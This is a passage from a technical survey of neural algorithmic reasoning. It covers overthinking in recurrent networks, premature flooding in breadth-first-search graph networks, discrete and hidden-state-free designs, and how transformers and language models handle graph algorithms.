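Benchmark searches usually end after a few steps, so training covers only the first few repetitions of the processor. A search through a maze can take hundreds of steps, and its answer depends on how the hidden state changes during repetitions that training didn't cover.

### Running for longer than in training

Extra rounds helped the maze networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues, but not indefinitely. In one example, the network drew the correct path at round 7, kept it at round 8, but got a few pixels wrong at round 9. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) called this kind of decline "overthinking" and proposed two remedies.

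The first, called recall, feeds the original problem into the block again at every round, so the network cannot lose it. The second, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of rounds, then trains it to reach the solution from that result in a random number of further rounds. The random start is meant to keep the network from learning behaviour tied to a particular round.

With both remedies, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes. With recall alone they solved 83%, and without recall they failed. The best networks solved 74% of 201 × 201 mazes. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with zeros after 50 rounds, the networks with recall solved the maze again from the input. When the researchers replaced it with the hidden state from a different maze, the networks went back to solving the input maze.

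Bansal and colleagues concluded that their networks converge to a fixed point, a state that further rounds don't change. Knutson and colleagues found that one of these networks, DT-Net, ended up alternating between two states on 98 of 100 mazes of size 59 × 59. It still solved them, so a network can keep a right answer without reaching a fixed point. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a looser condition, path independence, under which the network ends up behaving the same way wherever it starts. The rule x ← (x + 1)/2 is path independent because it approaches 1 from any starting number, but x ← x + 1 is not. Networks with more path independence gained more from extra rounds, and starting some training runs from random noise encouraged path independence.

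Overthinking still occurs in newer designs. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found it in transformers that repeat their layers. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a small network's accuracy on hard Sudoku puzzles peaked at an effective depth of 468 layers and then fell.

### Deep graphs and dense graphs

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, looked for similar failures in breadth-first search taught with hints. They drew 6,000 random training graphs of 4 to 16 nodes using the generator from SALSA-CLRS, the sparse benchmark by Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023). The depth of a graph, meaning the distance from the source to the farthest node, was at most five in 99% of the training graphs and never more than eight. Of the 61,200 training nodes, only 156 were more than five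 steps from the source.

The benchmark's larger test graphs are either dense and shallow or fairly deep and sparse. The researchers added two families of graphs: mazes without loops, and chains of 16-node cliques (fully connected groups), with two random edges joining each clique to the next.

| Graphs | Nodes | Average degree | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training graphs | 4 to 16 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
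| Benchmark, Erdős–Rényi | 800 | 15.1 | 4.1 |
| Benchmark, Delaunay (triangulated points in a plane) | 800 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Largest mazes | 1,024 | 2.0 | 402.9 |
| Chains of 64 cliques | 1,024 | 15.2 | 76.6 |

The processor updates each node with a recurrent unit. At every step it receives a marker on the source, each node's degree divided by 8, and the reached bits the network predicted at the previous step. It also receives the average and maximum of the neighbours' encoded reached bits, which are enough to carry out a step of breadth-first search exactly. The network therefore doesn't need its hidden state or the degree, but training doesn't prevent it from using them.

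### Fifteen correct steps

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained the network 23 times, each with a different seed. All 23 trained networks solved every test maze, and 17 also solved every chain of 32 and 64 cliques. The other six reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on the long chains. After some correct steps, they marked nodes as reached before the search had reached them, which the researchers call a premature flood. They never marked a node too late. On one chain of 64 cliques, the network with seed 13 made no errors for 15 steps, marked some nodes too early at step 16, and had marked all 1,024 nodes by step 17.

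Checking the final reached bits cannot detect this failure, just as it could not detect the "cheating" that Veličković and colleagues described. Measuring accuracy on predecessors detects only part of it. The researchers inferred each node's predecessor from the timing, taking the lowest-numbered neighbour that the network had marked one step earlier. If there was none, they took the node's lowest-numbered neighbour, which is sometimes right by luck. A rule that marks every node at step 1 gets 54% of predecessors right on the largest mazes without doing any search.

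On the chains of 64 cliques, the 23 networks predicted 90% of predecessors correctly on average. Seventeen were perfect or almost perfect, so the six that failed must have averaged about 63%, even though some of them marked most of the nodes at the wrong time. Similarly, three baseline networks that Minder and colleagues trained without hints predicted 98% to 99% of predecessors correctly on 800-node Erdős–Rényi graphs but got fewer than 5% of the graphs entirely right.

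Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore measured how far from the source the timing stays right. A network's exact-timing radius is 10, for example, if it marks at least 95% of the nodes at each distance from 0 to 10 at the correct step but falls short of 95% at distance 11. The table shows this radius for three of the six failing networks.

| Cliques in the chain | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | Nodes marked early, 64 cliques |
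|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible radius | 15 | 28 | 57 | 108 | – |
| Seed 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 92% |
| Seed 13 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 74% |
| Seed 2 | 15 | 28 | 33 | 25 | 22% |

A radius that stops growing while the chains get longer shows that the failure begins after a certain number of steps. Seeds 13 and 2 look perfect on chains of eight cliques because the search ends before the failure begins.

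### Resetting the hidden state

The early marks could come from the hidden state or from mistakes in the reached bits that the network feeds back to itself. To separate the two, the researchers set the hidden state to zero every four steps and kept the reached bits. This repaired five of the six networks completely, with a radius of 108, and harmed none of the healthy ones. The exception was seed 3, whose flood typically starts at step 4, before the first reset can help. This test used one interval fixed in advance, which makes it more convincing than an earlier version in which the researchers chose a different interval for each network after seeing when it failed.

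The fault is therefore in the hidden state, but depth alone does not cause it. All six networks were correct on every node of chains made of cliques of 4 or 8 nodes, which are about as deep but less dense.

### Raising the degree input

The processor's degree input averaged 0.62 over the training nodes, and 99% of them had at most 1.38. Nodes in a chain of 16-node cliques have an input of about 1.9 or more, and only one training node had an input that high. To test whether this input triggers the flood, the researchers set it to the same value at every node without changing the edges. On the chains of 64 cliques, seed 13 flooded earlier as the input rose, at step 48 with an input of 1.6, step 16 with 1.9, step 4 with 2.5 and step 2 with 3.0.

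An input of 1.9 also made all six networks flood on mazes, marking at least 90% of the nodes too early within 150 steps. The mazes still had an average degree of 2, so the input value alone was enough to cause the failure. Setting the input to 1.0 made all six networks exact on every test graph.

Most of the healthy networks have the same weakness at higher input values. The researchers probed six of them, and five flooded once the input reached a threshold between 2.2 and 2.9. Healthy and failing seeds therefore differ partly in where this threshold lies.

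### Does the hidden state count steps?

A network that learned to mark every node as reached after, say, 16 steps would also fit the training data, because no training search lasts that long. Bansal and colleagues designed their progressive loss to discourage this kind of counting but did not measure whether it occurs. Alternatively, the hidden state may drift towards "reached" only while the degree input is unusually high.

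To tell these apart, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi held the input at a typical value of 1.0 for the first k steps and then switched to the true value. The flood should begin at the usual step if the hidden state counts steps, since the first k are included in the count, and k steps later if it drifts. The table gives the median step at which the flood began for k = 32.

| Seed | True input throughout | Switched after 32 steps | Predicted if drifting | Predicted if counting |
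|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| 0 | 10 | 38 | 42 | 33 |
| 13 | 16 | 40 | 48 | 33 |
| 22 | 23 | 50 | 55 | 33 |
| 16 | 24.5 | 53 | 56.5 | 33 |
| 2 | 42 | 70.5 | 74 | 42 |

The researchers placed each result on a scale from 0 (drifting) to 1 (counting). They decided in advance to class a network as counting if its median over all graphs and values of k was 0.75 or more, and as drifting if it was 0.25 or less. Three networks drifted, three fell in between with medians of 0.27 to 0.40, and none counted. A second test, which moved hidden states from a run with the typical input into a fresh run with the true input, put each network in the same class as the first test had. The criterion does not rule out a small counting component, which would explain why the flood usually came a little sooner than pure drift predicts.

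They also looked at nodes that the search could not yet have influenced, feeding in the correct reached bits at each step so that a node marked too early could not affect others. The readout for these nodes climbed steadily towards the threshold for "reached" when the degree input was high, and at most a fifth as much when it was typical. Reading the step number from the hidden state would not have settled the question, because even an untrained recurrent unit's state contains that number.

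### What removes the failure

The next table compares changes to training or to the input. The last column covers shallow but dense graphs, where the same degree input causes errors.

| Change | Seeds that solve the long chains, out of 23 | Predecessors right, 800-node Erdős–Rényi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 58% |
| Progressive loss | 18 | 62% |
| Random starting states | 22 | 54% |
| Gradients cut between steps | 23 | 77% |
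| Degree input fixed at 1.0 after training | 23 | 100% |
| Training without the degree input | 23 | 100% |
| 200 dense graphs added to training | 23 | 100% |

Progressive loss barely helped, which makes sense if the failing networks are not counting. The design already included recall, since the network receives its inputs again at every step, but those inputs include the harmful degree value. Random starting states look better, but with 23 seeds the difference between one failure and six could be chance. The researchers tried progressive loss and random starting states at only one setting each.

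In ordinary training, an error at step 10 also adjusts the weights through their effect on steps 1 to 9. With the gradients cut, each step's error adjusts the weights only through that step, although the hidden state still passes forward. None of the 23 networks trained this way flooded. An exact test of six failures against none gives p = 0.031, which rises to 0.16 after correction for the study's eight main comparisons. Zero failures in 23 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The researchers probed three of these networks, and all three flooded once the degree input reached 2.2 or more. Their errors on dense shallow graphs show that cutting gradients does not remove the underlying sensitivity.

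The 200 added training graphs were chains of eight cliques, so success on longer chains does not show transfer to an unseen family. But adding them also raised accuracy to 100% on Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of 33, whose degree inputs reach 4.6, compared with only about 2.25 in the added graphs. The density of the added graphs mattered more than their depth. Adding 2,000 chains of four cliques, none deeper than the deepest original training graph, removed every flood. When 2,000 deep but sparse grids were added instead, one network still failed on the long chains, and accuracy on the dense Erdős–Rényi graphs was only 44%.

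### Processors with sums or a residual update

The researchers then changed the processor. One version replaced the averages over neighbours with sums. Another kept the averages but replaced the recurrent unit with a residual update, which adds the message to the old hidden state and rescales the result.

| Seeds that solve the long chains, out of 23 | Ordinary gradients | Gradients cut |
|---|---|---|
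| Averages, with degree input | 17 | 23 |
| Averages, no degree input | 23 | 23 |
| Sums, no degree input | 8 | 13 |
| Residual update, with degree input | 0 | 0 |
| Residual update, no degree input | 15 | 19 |

Cutting gradients does not protect either version, and removing the degree input does not fully protect them, because a sum over neighbours still depends on how many there are. Of the 25 failing networks with sums, ten flooded, 14 marked nodes too late or never, and one did both. Scaling the hidden-state sum down to the equivalent of five neighbours, the training median, repaired 15 of the 25, so the sum's size explains many of the failures but not all.

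The effect of dense training graphs did carry over to the residual version. With the 200 chains added, at least 22 of 23 seeds solved the long chains with each kind of training.

### Failure at a fixed step

The networks supplied with SALSA-CLRS have no degree input and take the maximum over neighbours, so the researchers expected flooding in at most one seed per design. They trained three designs, GIN, PGN and RecGNN, with the benchmark's code. Among seeds that timed the search correctly on 16-node graphs, three of seven flooded on the longest chains for GIN, one of ten for PGN and none of eight for RecGNN.

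These floods don't depend on density. The four networks first failed at around steps 18, 28, 39 and 94 on the longest chains, and at the same steps on the largest mazes. Counting would make a network fail at a fixed step, but the researchers did not run the switching test on these networks, so the cause is unknown.

One of the benchmark's own test sets is deep enough to show the earliest of these failures. On Delaunay graphs with 1,600 nodes, where the search takes about 22 steps on average, the GIN network that fails at step 18 flooded in 199 of 200 graphs. Searches on the other test sets mostly end too soon to show the failure. These designs predict predecessors separately from the reached bits, and even RecGNN, which never flooded, got only 48% of predecessors right on the longest chains.

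### Deeper searches on graphs of the same size

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi tested only breadth-first search, and their account of the degree input is based on six failing networks. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) tested running networks for extra steps on several tasks, keeping the input size fixed while the problem got deeper. For reachability, they used 16-node graphs whose searches take 2 to 12 steps, and trained only on the shallow ones. Their main design solved 92% of instances at the first unseen depth, and still solved 92% when run for 128 steps. When they made the graphs larger instead, networks that worked at the training sizes failed completely.

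Training for this design penalizes changes in the hidden state at the last step. A network trained without this penalty scored slightly higher at first, at 97%, but by 128 steps it had lost 37 percentage points at its worst depth. Across all tasks, the hidden states of 17 trained networks settled, and none of these networks lost more than 0.4 points from extra steps.

Viakhirev and colleagues also prove that extra steps cannot change the answer if the total distance the hidden state still has to move is smaller than its distance from the nearest state with a different answer. Small steps alone are not enough. A readout that starts 1.55 below its threshold and rises by 0.1 at each step stays on the right side for 15 steps and crosses at the 16th, much like the distant nodes in the flooding networks. A hidden state can also settle on a wrong answer. When the researchers removed the structured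 message passing from their Sudoku network, its hidden state settled faster than in any other version, but the network solved no puzzles.

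## Networks restricted to exact intermediate states

Resetting the hidden state repaired most of the flooding networks, because the reached bits alone were enough to continue the search. Those bits are exactly 0 or 1, so small errors cannot build up in them over a long run, as they can in a hidden state. Several research groups have therefore limited what a network can carry from one step to the next. The mildest restriction removes the hidden state, and stricter ones force every node into one of a few allowed states.

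### Removing the hidden state

In the CLRS benchmark, the hints at each step describe the algorithm's whole current state. For insertion sort, they give the current order of the list, the item inserted last and the current position, which together determine the next step. *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Bohde, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a network therefore needs no other information from earlier steps. Standard networks still receive their previous hidden state along with their predicted hints. The paper's ForgetNet removes the hidden state, so only the predicted hints pass from one step to the next.

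The table shows average scores over ten runs on the benchmark's larger test instances.

| Algorithm | With hidden state | ForgetNet | G-ForgetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 30.3% | 97.1% | 74.3% |
| Insertion sort | 70.6% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Bubble sort | 61.9% | 75.1% | 83.2% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 53.0% | 38.1% | 56.3% |
| Simple string matching | 80.3% | 62.2% | 97.0% |
| Average of all thirty | 73.2% | 79.0% | 82.9% |

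ForgetNet did better than the network with a hidden state on 23 of the 30 algorithms, but depth-first search alone accounts for about two-fifths of the gain in average score. The gain on depth-first search almost disappeared when one processor learned all 30 algorithms together, with ForgetNet scoring 38.5% and the network with a hidden state 36.4%.

Removing the hidden state also makes training harder. Suppose that, early in training on the four-node Bellman-Ford example, the network predicts a distance of 7 instead of 4 for node b after step 1. A correct second step would then give node c the value 7 + 1 = 8, but the training target is still 5, so the network is penalised for adding correctly. These errors accumulate over the steps. On Floyd-Warshall, ForgetNet's training loss stayed above the standard network's, and the gap was widest at the later steps.

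G-ForgetNet lets the network use its hidden state early in training and then discourages it. A learned gate multiplies each number in the old hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1, and a penalty pushes these factors towards 0. In the training runs that Bohde and colleagues plotted, the gated hidden state shrank to nearly zero. G-ForgetNet beat the standard network on all thirty algorithms but did much worse than ForgetNet on depth-first search, perhaps because relying on the hidden state early in training has a lasting effect. Without the penalty, G-ForgetNet's average was only 79.3%.

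Neither version guarantees exact steps, because a predicted distance can still be slightly wrong, and a misleading input can still cause errors. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi ran a similar network without a hidden state 23 times, and it never flooded, but it got 31% of predecessors wrong on dense 800-node graphs.

### A few allowed states and a separate path for numbers

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, restrict the network much further by requiring each node and edge to be in one of a fixed, finite set of states after every step. Yandex Research's short explanation of the method, *Discrete neural algorithmic reasoning*, uses the example of breadth-first search, where a node is either discovered or not, and an edge either points to a node's predecessor or doesn't.

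Each node receives one message, from whichever neighbour has the highest attention score, or from itself if its own score is highest. In the four-node example, nodes a and b are both neighbours of s, which is already discovered at the first step. If the network has learned to give discovered neighbours the highest scores, a and b each receive a message from s and become discovered. Node c's only neighbour is b, which is still undiscovered, so c doesn't change until the second step. Because each node receives only one message, other messages can't dilute the right one on larger graphs, as they can in ordinary attention.

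Edge weights and distances can take any value, so they cannot be part of a finite state. The network keeps them on a separate path and can use them in only two ways. It can find out which edge has the smallest or largest number, which lets it choose between neighbours whose states are equally attractive. It can also keep a number, add 1 to it or pass it on, by setting switches that are either 0 or 1. For the edge from node i to node j, the number $s_{ij}$ becomes

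$$s_{ij}'=\text{inc}_{ij}+\text{keep}_{ij}\,s_{ij}+\text{push}_i\,s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the number stored at node i. In the example, node a has distance 1 and the edge a–b has weight 2. With inc = 0 and the other two switches at 1, the edge's number becomes 3, the length of the route to b through a. The formula does the addition, and the network only learns when to use it. No setting of the switches can multiply a distance by 1.001, the kind of small error that added up to hundreds on a 1,000-node path.

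Hard choices provide no useful gradient, so the network trains with soft mixtures of the options, which gradually sharpen until they are almost hard. Training also uses teacher forcing, which supplies the correct previous state at every step. This suits a discrete network because, as long as all its choices have been correct, its own state is exactly the one that training would have supplied.

### Perfect scores on graphs a hundred times larger

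Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on six algorithms from SALSA-CLRS, using random graphs of at most 16 nodes, and tested it on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. Four of the algorithms are familiar. The other two find a maximal independent set (one to which no more nodes can be added) and a node's eccentricity (its distance to the farthest node). The table compares the network's results on 1,600-node graphs with those of a pointer graph network, the stronger of two baselines.

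| Algorithm | Baseline, nodes right | Baseline, graphs right | Discrete network, graphs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Dijkstra | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Prim | 66.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Eccentricity | – | 83.0% | 100% |

The discrete network scored 100% at every size with all five seeds, and a single network trained on all six algorithms also scored 100%. Training for one algorithm took 1,000 weight updates and less than an hour. The same design without discrete states did no better than the baselines, so the separate path for numbers cannot explain the success by itself. The network runs for as many steps as the reference algorithm takes, so it does not learn when to stop.

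Checking the network's behaviour case by case supports these scores more strongly than tests alone can. For breadth-first search, the first check is that an undiscovered node always selects a discovered neighbour over an undiscovered one. The next is that a message from a discovered neighbour makes the node discovered, while a message from an undiscovered one leaves it unchanged. A similar check covers discovered nodes, and another confirms that the numbers only break ties. If every case is right and all states are right after one step, they are also right after the next, whatever the size or shape of the graph.

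Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks by hand in this way and found they follow the intended algorithms. The guarantee therefore also covers the deep, dense graphs that caused other networks to flood. Unlike the theorems about Bellman-Ford, it needs no bound on the training loss and no special training graphs. But it applies only to a network that has passed the check, and the researchers cannot guarantee that every training run produces one.

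### Breadth-first search without hints

The hints provide the list of states and the correct changes between them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova also trained networks on breadth-first search without hints, specifying only the number of states. They varied that number, the size of the training graphs and the training schedule, but no network reached a perfect score even on validation data.

The best networks had learned a shortcut in which they tended to use a separate one of their k node states for each distance from the source. This gives mostly right answers on shallow graphs but fails at distances greater than k. Breadth-first search needs only two node states and two edge states. A network limited to these has too few states to represent each distance separately, and the researchers argue that a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs would then imply correctness on graphs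 of any size. Like the sparsity penalty for Bellman-Ford, this approach relies on making the network too small to hold a shortcut. However, training did not find the small solution for breadth-first search, as it had for Bellman-Ford.

### Insertion sort on a chain

Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied the same idea to insertion sort after finding that a standard benchmark network didn't follow the algorithm. The network had low accuracy on a representative hint throughout the run, yet after four steps its hidden state already decoded to the sorted list in half of the tests.

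Sorting early isn't necessarily a fault, though Mylonas and Spyropoulos call it a shortcut. The network connects every pair of items, so it can compare each item with all the others at once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* that networks trained without hints tend towards such parallel processing, and that following a sequential algorithm can be a worse choice for them. But what these networks learn carries over poorly. The comparable network in Bohde and colleagues' tests scored only 71% on insertion sort with 64 items.

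The discrete version arranges the items in a chain, and each item exchanges messages only with its neighbours and one central node. To insert the 3 in the list 2, 4, 6, 3, 7, the algorithm swaps it with 6, then with 4, and stops when it reaches 2. Every node holds a number and one of six states. For example, one state marks the item being inserted, another marks the item to its left, and a third marks the item to insert next. The network receives the result of each comparison between neighbouring numbers as an input, and learns when two neighbours should swap numbers and how the states should change.

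The next item may be far from where the current insertion ends, so information from its neighbours is not enough to determine when it should start. The central node collects information from the whole chain and broadcasts it to every item. This node has its own training target, which is whether the current insertion continues or ends.

| Items | Lists sorted with the central node's target | Lists sorted without it |
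|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100% | 0% |
| 64 | 100% | 0% |
| 128 | 100% | 0% |

Both versions trained only on lists of 16 numbers. Sorting 16 random numbers this way takes about 70 steps, and sorting 128 takes about 4,200. If each step had even a 0.1% chance of error, fewer than 2% of the longer runs would be error-free, so the successful network's steps must be almost perfectly reliable.

The network trained without the extra target failed even at the training length. It had the same chain, states, comparisons and central node, and it received the correct states and numbers as targets at every step. All the information it needed was available, but training did not teach it to use that information.

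The evidence that the successful network generalizes is also weaker than for the graph-algorithm network. Its central node takes a weighted average over all edges of the chain, so the weight on the one relevant edge may shrink as the list grows. The network could therefore still fail on much longer lists, despite its perfect score at 128 items.

### Training on the instructions themselves

Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, go further and use the algorithm's instructions as the training data. Each node's state is a string of bits, and each training example pairs a pattern in one part of the string with the bits that should result. When the trained networks run, several patterns can match at once, and the networks must combine the results. A fixed rule then rounds every output to 0 or 1. Each node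 writes its messages into its own slot, so that adding messages from several neighbours doesn't mix them.

Under these conditions, Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues prove that training produces a network that executes breadth-first search, depth-first search or Bellman-Ford without error, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The other theorems about Bellman-Ford assume that training reaches a low loss, whereas this proof covers training itself. However, it assumes infinitely wide networks and limits each node's memory and number of neighbours. The training set is already a program, so the network doesn't have to infer the algorithm from examples of its behaviour.

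Related designs put the exact states in other places. The transformer in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) converts its hidden state into discrete symbols and back after every step, with a training target for each step. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from a trained network, then verifies that the model agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This verification covers the extracted model, and extending it to the network itself requires further assumptions.

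### Why not run the algorithm?

The designs with the most reliable transfer leave the least to learn.

| Design | What the designers supply | What training has to find |
|---|---|---|
| ForgetNet | Hints for every step | How to compute each step, including any arithmetic |
| Discrete graph network | Hints, a list of states, exact comparison and addition | Changes of state, which neighbour to prefer, when to move numbers |
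| Discrete insertion sort | Chain, six states, comparisons, end-of-insertion target | Changes of state, when to swap |
| Training on instructions | Every instruction in binary, message slots, rounding | How to combine the given instructions |

Mylonas and Spyropoulos describe this as a trade-off, in which more reliable execution requires knowing more about the solution in advance. Supporters can reply that all learning needs some inductive bias, and that exact states are a natural one for algorithms. A discrete network learned six algorithms exactly from graphs of at most 16 nodes, so small training graphs alone cannot explain why less restricted networks fail on large ones. Mylonas and Spyropoulos say they wanted to find out which constraints and targets a network needs, since ordinary insertion sort already sorts perfectly.

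For getting answers, though, a network that reproduces Dijkstra's algorithm exactly has no obvious advantage over the algorithm itself. He and colleagues want papers in the field to answer "why not just run the algorithm?" They find neural execution hard to justify where an efficient classical method exists or where users need a certificate that the answer is correct. They see a better case for it when the inputs are noisy or come from another network, and the whole system has to be trained together. One example is finding a route across a video-game map when the cost of crossing each kind of terrain has to be estimated from the image.

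An ordinary algorithm in such a system needs a single number for each cost, and a poor estimate makes it solve the wrong problem. Veličković and Blundell argued in 2021 that a neural executor avoids this bottleneck because it works with vectors, which can hold more information. Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, tested the claim on a map task of this kind. Modules based on an algorithm beat those without one, but networks trained to imitate the algorithm did not overcome the bottleneck. Ong proposed that an embedded algorithm is limited mainly because it runs only once, and found strong evidence that running several copies in parallel removes the limit while keeping the algorithm's guarantees.

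Discrete networks seem even less suited to this use. They also keep single numbers for costs and distances, so they should have the same bottleneck, and their hard choices block the gradients needed to train the rest of the system. The soft choices used in training would let gradients through, but the case-by-case guarantee doesn't cover them. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova leave noisy, real-world data and a fuller study of training without hints for future work.

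## Language models on the same algorithms

A language model that reasons in writing also carries its state from step to step in exact symbols, because every word it writes comes from a fixed vocabulary. Current language models are transformers, networks that process sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words). They receive a graph as text, such as a list of weighted edges, and must work out from this text which nodes are neighbours, whereas a message-passing network has the edges built into its structure.

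In each layer of a transformer, attention lets every position draw on every other, though most language models restrict it to earlier ones. Information can therefore pass between distant nodes in a single layer. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many sequential steps the model can compute for each token. A model with 100 layers can't carry out the 999 rounds of Bellman-Ford on a 1,000-node path at one round per layer. If it writes down the distances after every round, it can run as many rounds as fit in its context, because each new token passes through all the layers again and can draw on everything written so far.

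### How many layers connectivity needs

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, worked out how large a transformer must be to solve various graph tasks in a single pass. Let N be the number of nodes and edges. One layer with short vectors is enough to find a node's degree or check whether an edge exists. Connectivity (whether a path joins two nodes) needs a number of layers proportional to log N, with vectors whose length grows as a small power of N. The proof that fewer layers are not enough depends on an unproven conjecture about parallel computing. Their construction for shortest paths also uses about log N layers, but its vector length grows slightly faster than √N.

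The logarithm appears because each layer can multiply the distance information has covered, while a round of message passing adds only one edge. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simplified transformer. Its input is a matrix A with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and for every node paired with itself. An entry of $A^k$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most k edges apart. Attention multiplies its input by itself twice, once to compare positions and once to collect their contents, so the first layer can produce $A^3$ and the second can produce $(A^3)^3=A^9$. L layers can therefore reach nodes up to $3^L$ edges away. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, so two layers are enough to connect them, while message passing needs nine rounds.

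Ye and colleagues prove that a model with $L$ layers can correctly identify which nodes are connected in every graph whose connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart. When connected nodes can be farther apart, no $L$-layer model with non-negative weights is right on every graph. Trained networks had the same limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks, including an ordinary transformer, were reliable only for pairs up to nine edges apart.

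Such theorems establish which functions a network can represent, and Sanford and colleagues note that this does not make them learnable. They also trained networks on a benchmark of small graphs called GraphQA:

| Network | Training examples | Connectivity | Shortest path | Node degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing | 1,000 | 94.0% | 66.8% | 99.4% |
| Message passing | 100,000 | 94.4% | 72.6% | 99.8% |
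| Transformer, 60 million weights | 1,000 | 92.9% | 57.4% | 31.6% |
| Transformer, 60 million weights | 100,000 | 98.0% | 97.1% | 91.7% |
| Pretrained transformer, 11 billion weights | 1,000 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 68.8% |

The message-passing network learns degree from few examples, as expected from its structure, while the small transformer needs far more data and still makes mistakes. With enough data, the transformer does better on the two tasks that involve distant nodes. According to the paper's text, message passing is still ahead on shortest paths with the larger training set, but the paper's figures contradict this. The connectivity scores are less impressive than they look because another graph network scored 83.8% with either training set, probably by always giving the more common answer.

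### When training finds the degree shortcut

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 nodes and an edge probability of 0.08. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of this kind. On graphs made up of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node cliques, they got almost no graphs entirely right. Two layers are enough to handle both kinds of graph, so the architecture did not cause these failures.

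To explain the failure, they split the simplified network's weights into two parts. One part combines information only along edges and computes powers of A. The other uses nodes' degrees instead of the particular edges between them, in effect predicting that any two high-degree nodes are connected. This shortcut works on most random graphs. But in the two cliques every node has degree 9, so the degrees can't be used to tell that the cliques are separate.

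The training graphs determine which part grows. If two connected nodes are more than $3^L$ edges apart, the powers of A cannot detect the connection, and only the degree rule can reduce the error. For graphs with shorter paths, the powers of A are enough, and the disconnected graphs among them penalise the degree rule for predicting false connections. When Ye and colleagues removed from the training set all graphs with distances above nine, the ordinary two-layer transformer succeeded on the pairs of chains, and its results on the cliques also improved.

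Training only on very easy graphs didn't work either. A one-layer network can handle distances up to three, but it failed on longer chains when the training graphs had no distances above two. Including distances of four encouraged the shortcut. The training set had to include distances up to the network's limit without going far beyond it, although a small share of harder graphs did no harm.

A different shortcut is possible when a transformer learns the connections of one fixed graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) considers directed grids, where one node can reach another exactly when none of the first node's coordinates is larger than the second's. A model that has learned the coordinates can compare them instead of searching. Separate chains have no such ordering, so the paper's hypothesis is that grids with few dimensions are easier to learn.

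### Thirty algorithms written as text

*The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) converts the thirty algorithms of CLRS-30 into text. For insertion sort, the prompt gives the list 5 2 4 3 1, and the model must write the list after each insertion, starting with 2 5 4 3 1 and 2 4 5 3 1, and finally the sorted list. To save space, the text shows only the variable that ends up as the answer. For some algorithms, such as depth-first search, one step may therefore not contain everything needed to work out the next.

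The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a language model with about two billion weights, on all thirty algorithms at selected input sizes and tested it on new instances with up to 64 items, without a code interpreter. It did much better than Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose model that had seen two worked examples in its prompt. But its accuracy soon dropped outside the range of training sizes, and the researchers concluded that language models "barely extrapolate at all", while message-passing networks easily handle inputs four times as large. Randomising the numbers that mark each token's position helped a little.

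This comparison probably overstates the gap. CLRS-Text counts an answer as correct only if the whole output matches, whereas the graph version gives credit for each correct pointer, which can produce far higher scores on tasks such as depth-first search. The models are also from 2024, so their scores do not show what current models can do.

### Answering directly, in steps or with code

A language model can find a shortest path in three ways. It can answer directly, in which case its layers have to do the whole computation. It can write out intermediate steps and continue from them. Or it can write a program, which a computer then runs.

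When a language model answers by writing a program, the Python interpreter performs the comparisons and additions, as reliably on 10,000 nodes as on ten. The model only has to produce a correct implementation of the algorithm. Running the algorithm this way is useful to anyone who needs the path, but it provides no evidence about whether the network could carry out the algorithm itself. That evidence comes only from answers the model gives directly or works out in written steps.

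In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated writing a program from running it. They tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 40 tasks that ranged from arithmetic to graph algorithms and NP-hard problems. The models answered correctly in 17.21% of cases when they reasoned in ordinary language, 17.37% when they wrote a program and worked through it themselves in text, and 48.84% when Python ran the same programs.

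The models therefore gained a lot from reliable execution of the procedure and almost nothing from stating it precisely. In 33% of cases, running the program in Python succeeded where the model's own simulation failed, and the reverse happened in 1.6%. The Python programs could also call scientific libraries, so some may have used a ready-made solver. None of the six models was among the strongest of 2026, and the size of the gap may be quite different for those.

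### Accuracy on larger graphs

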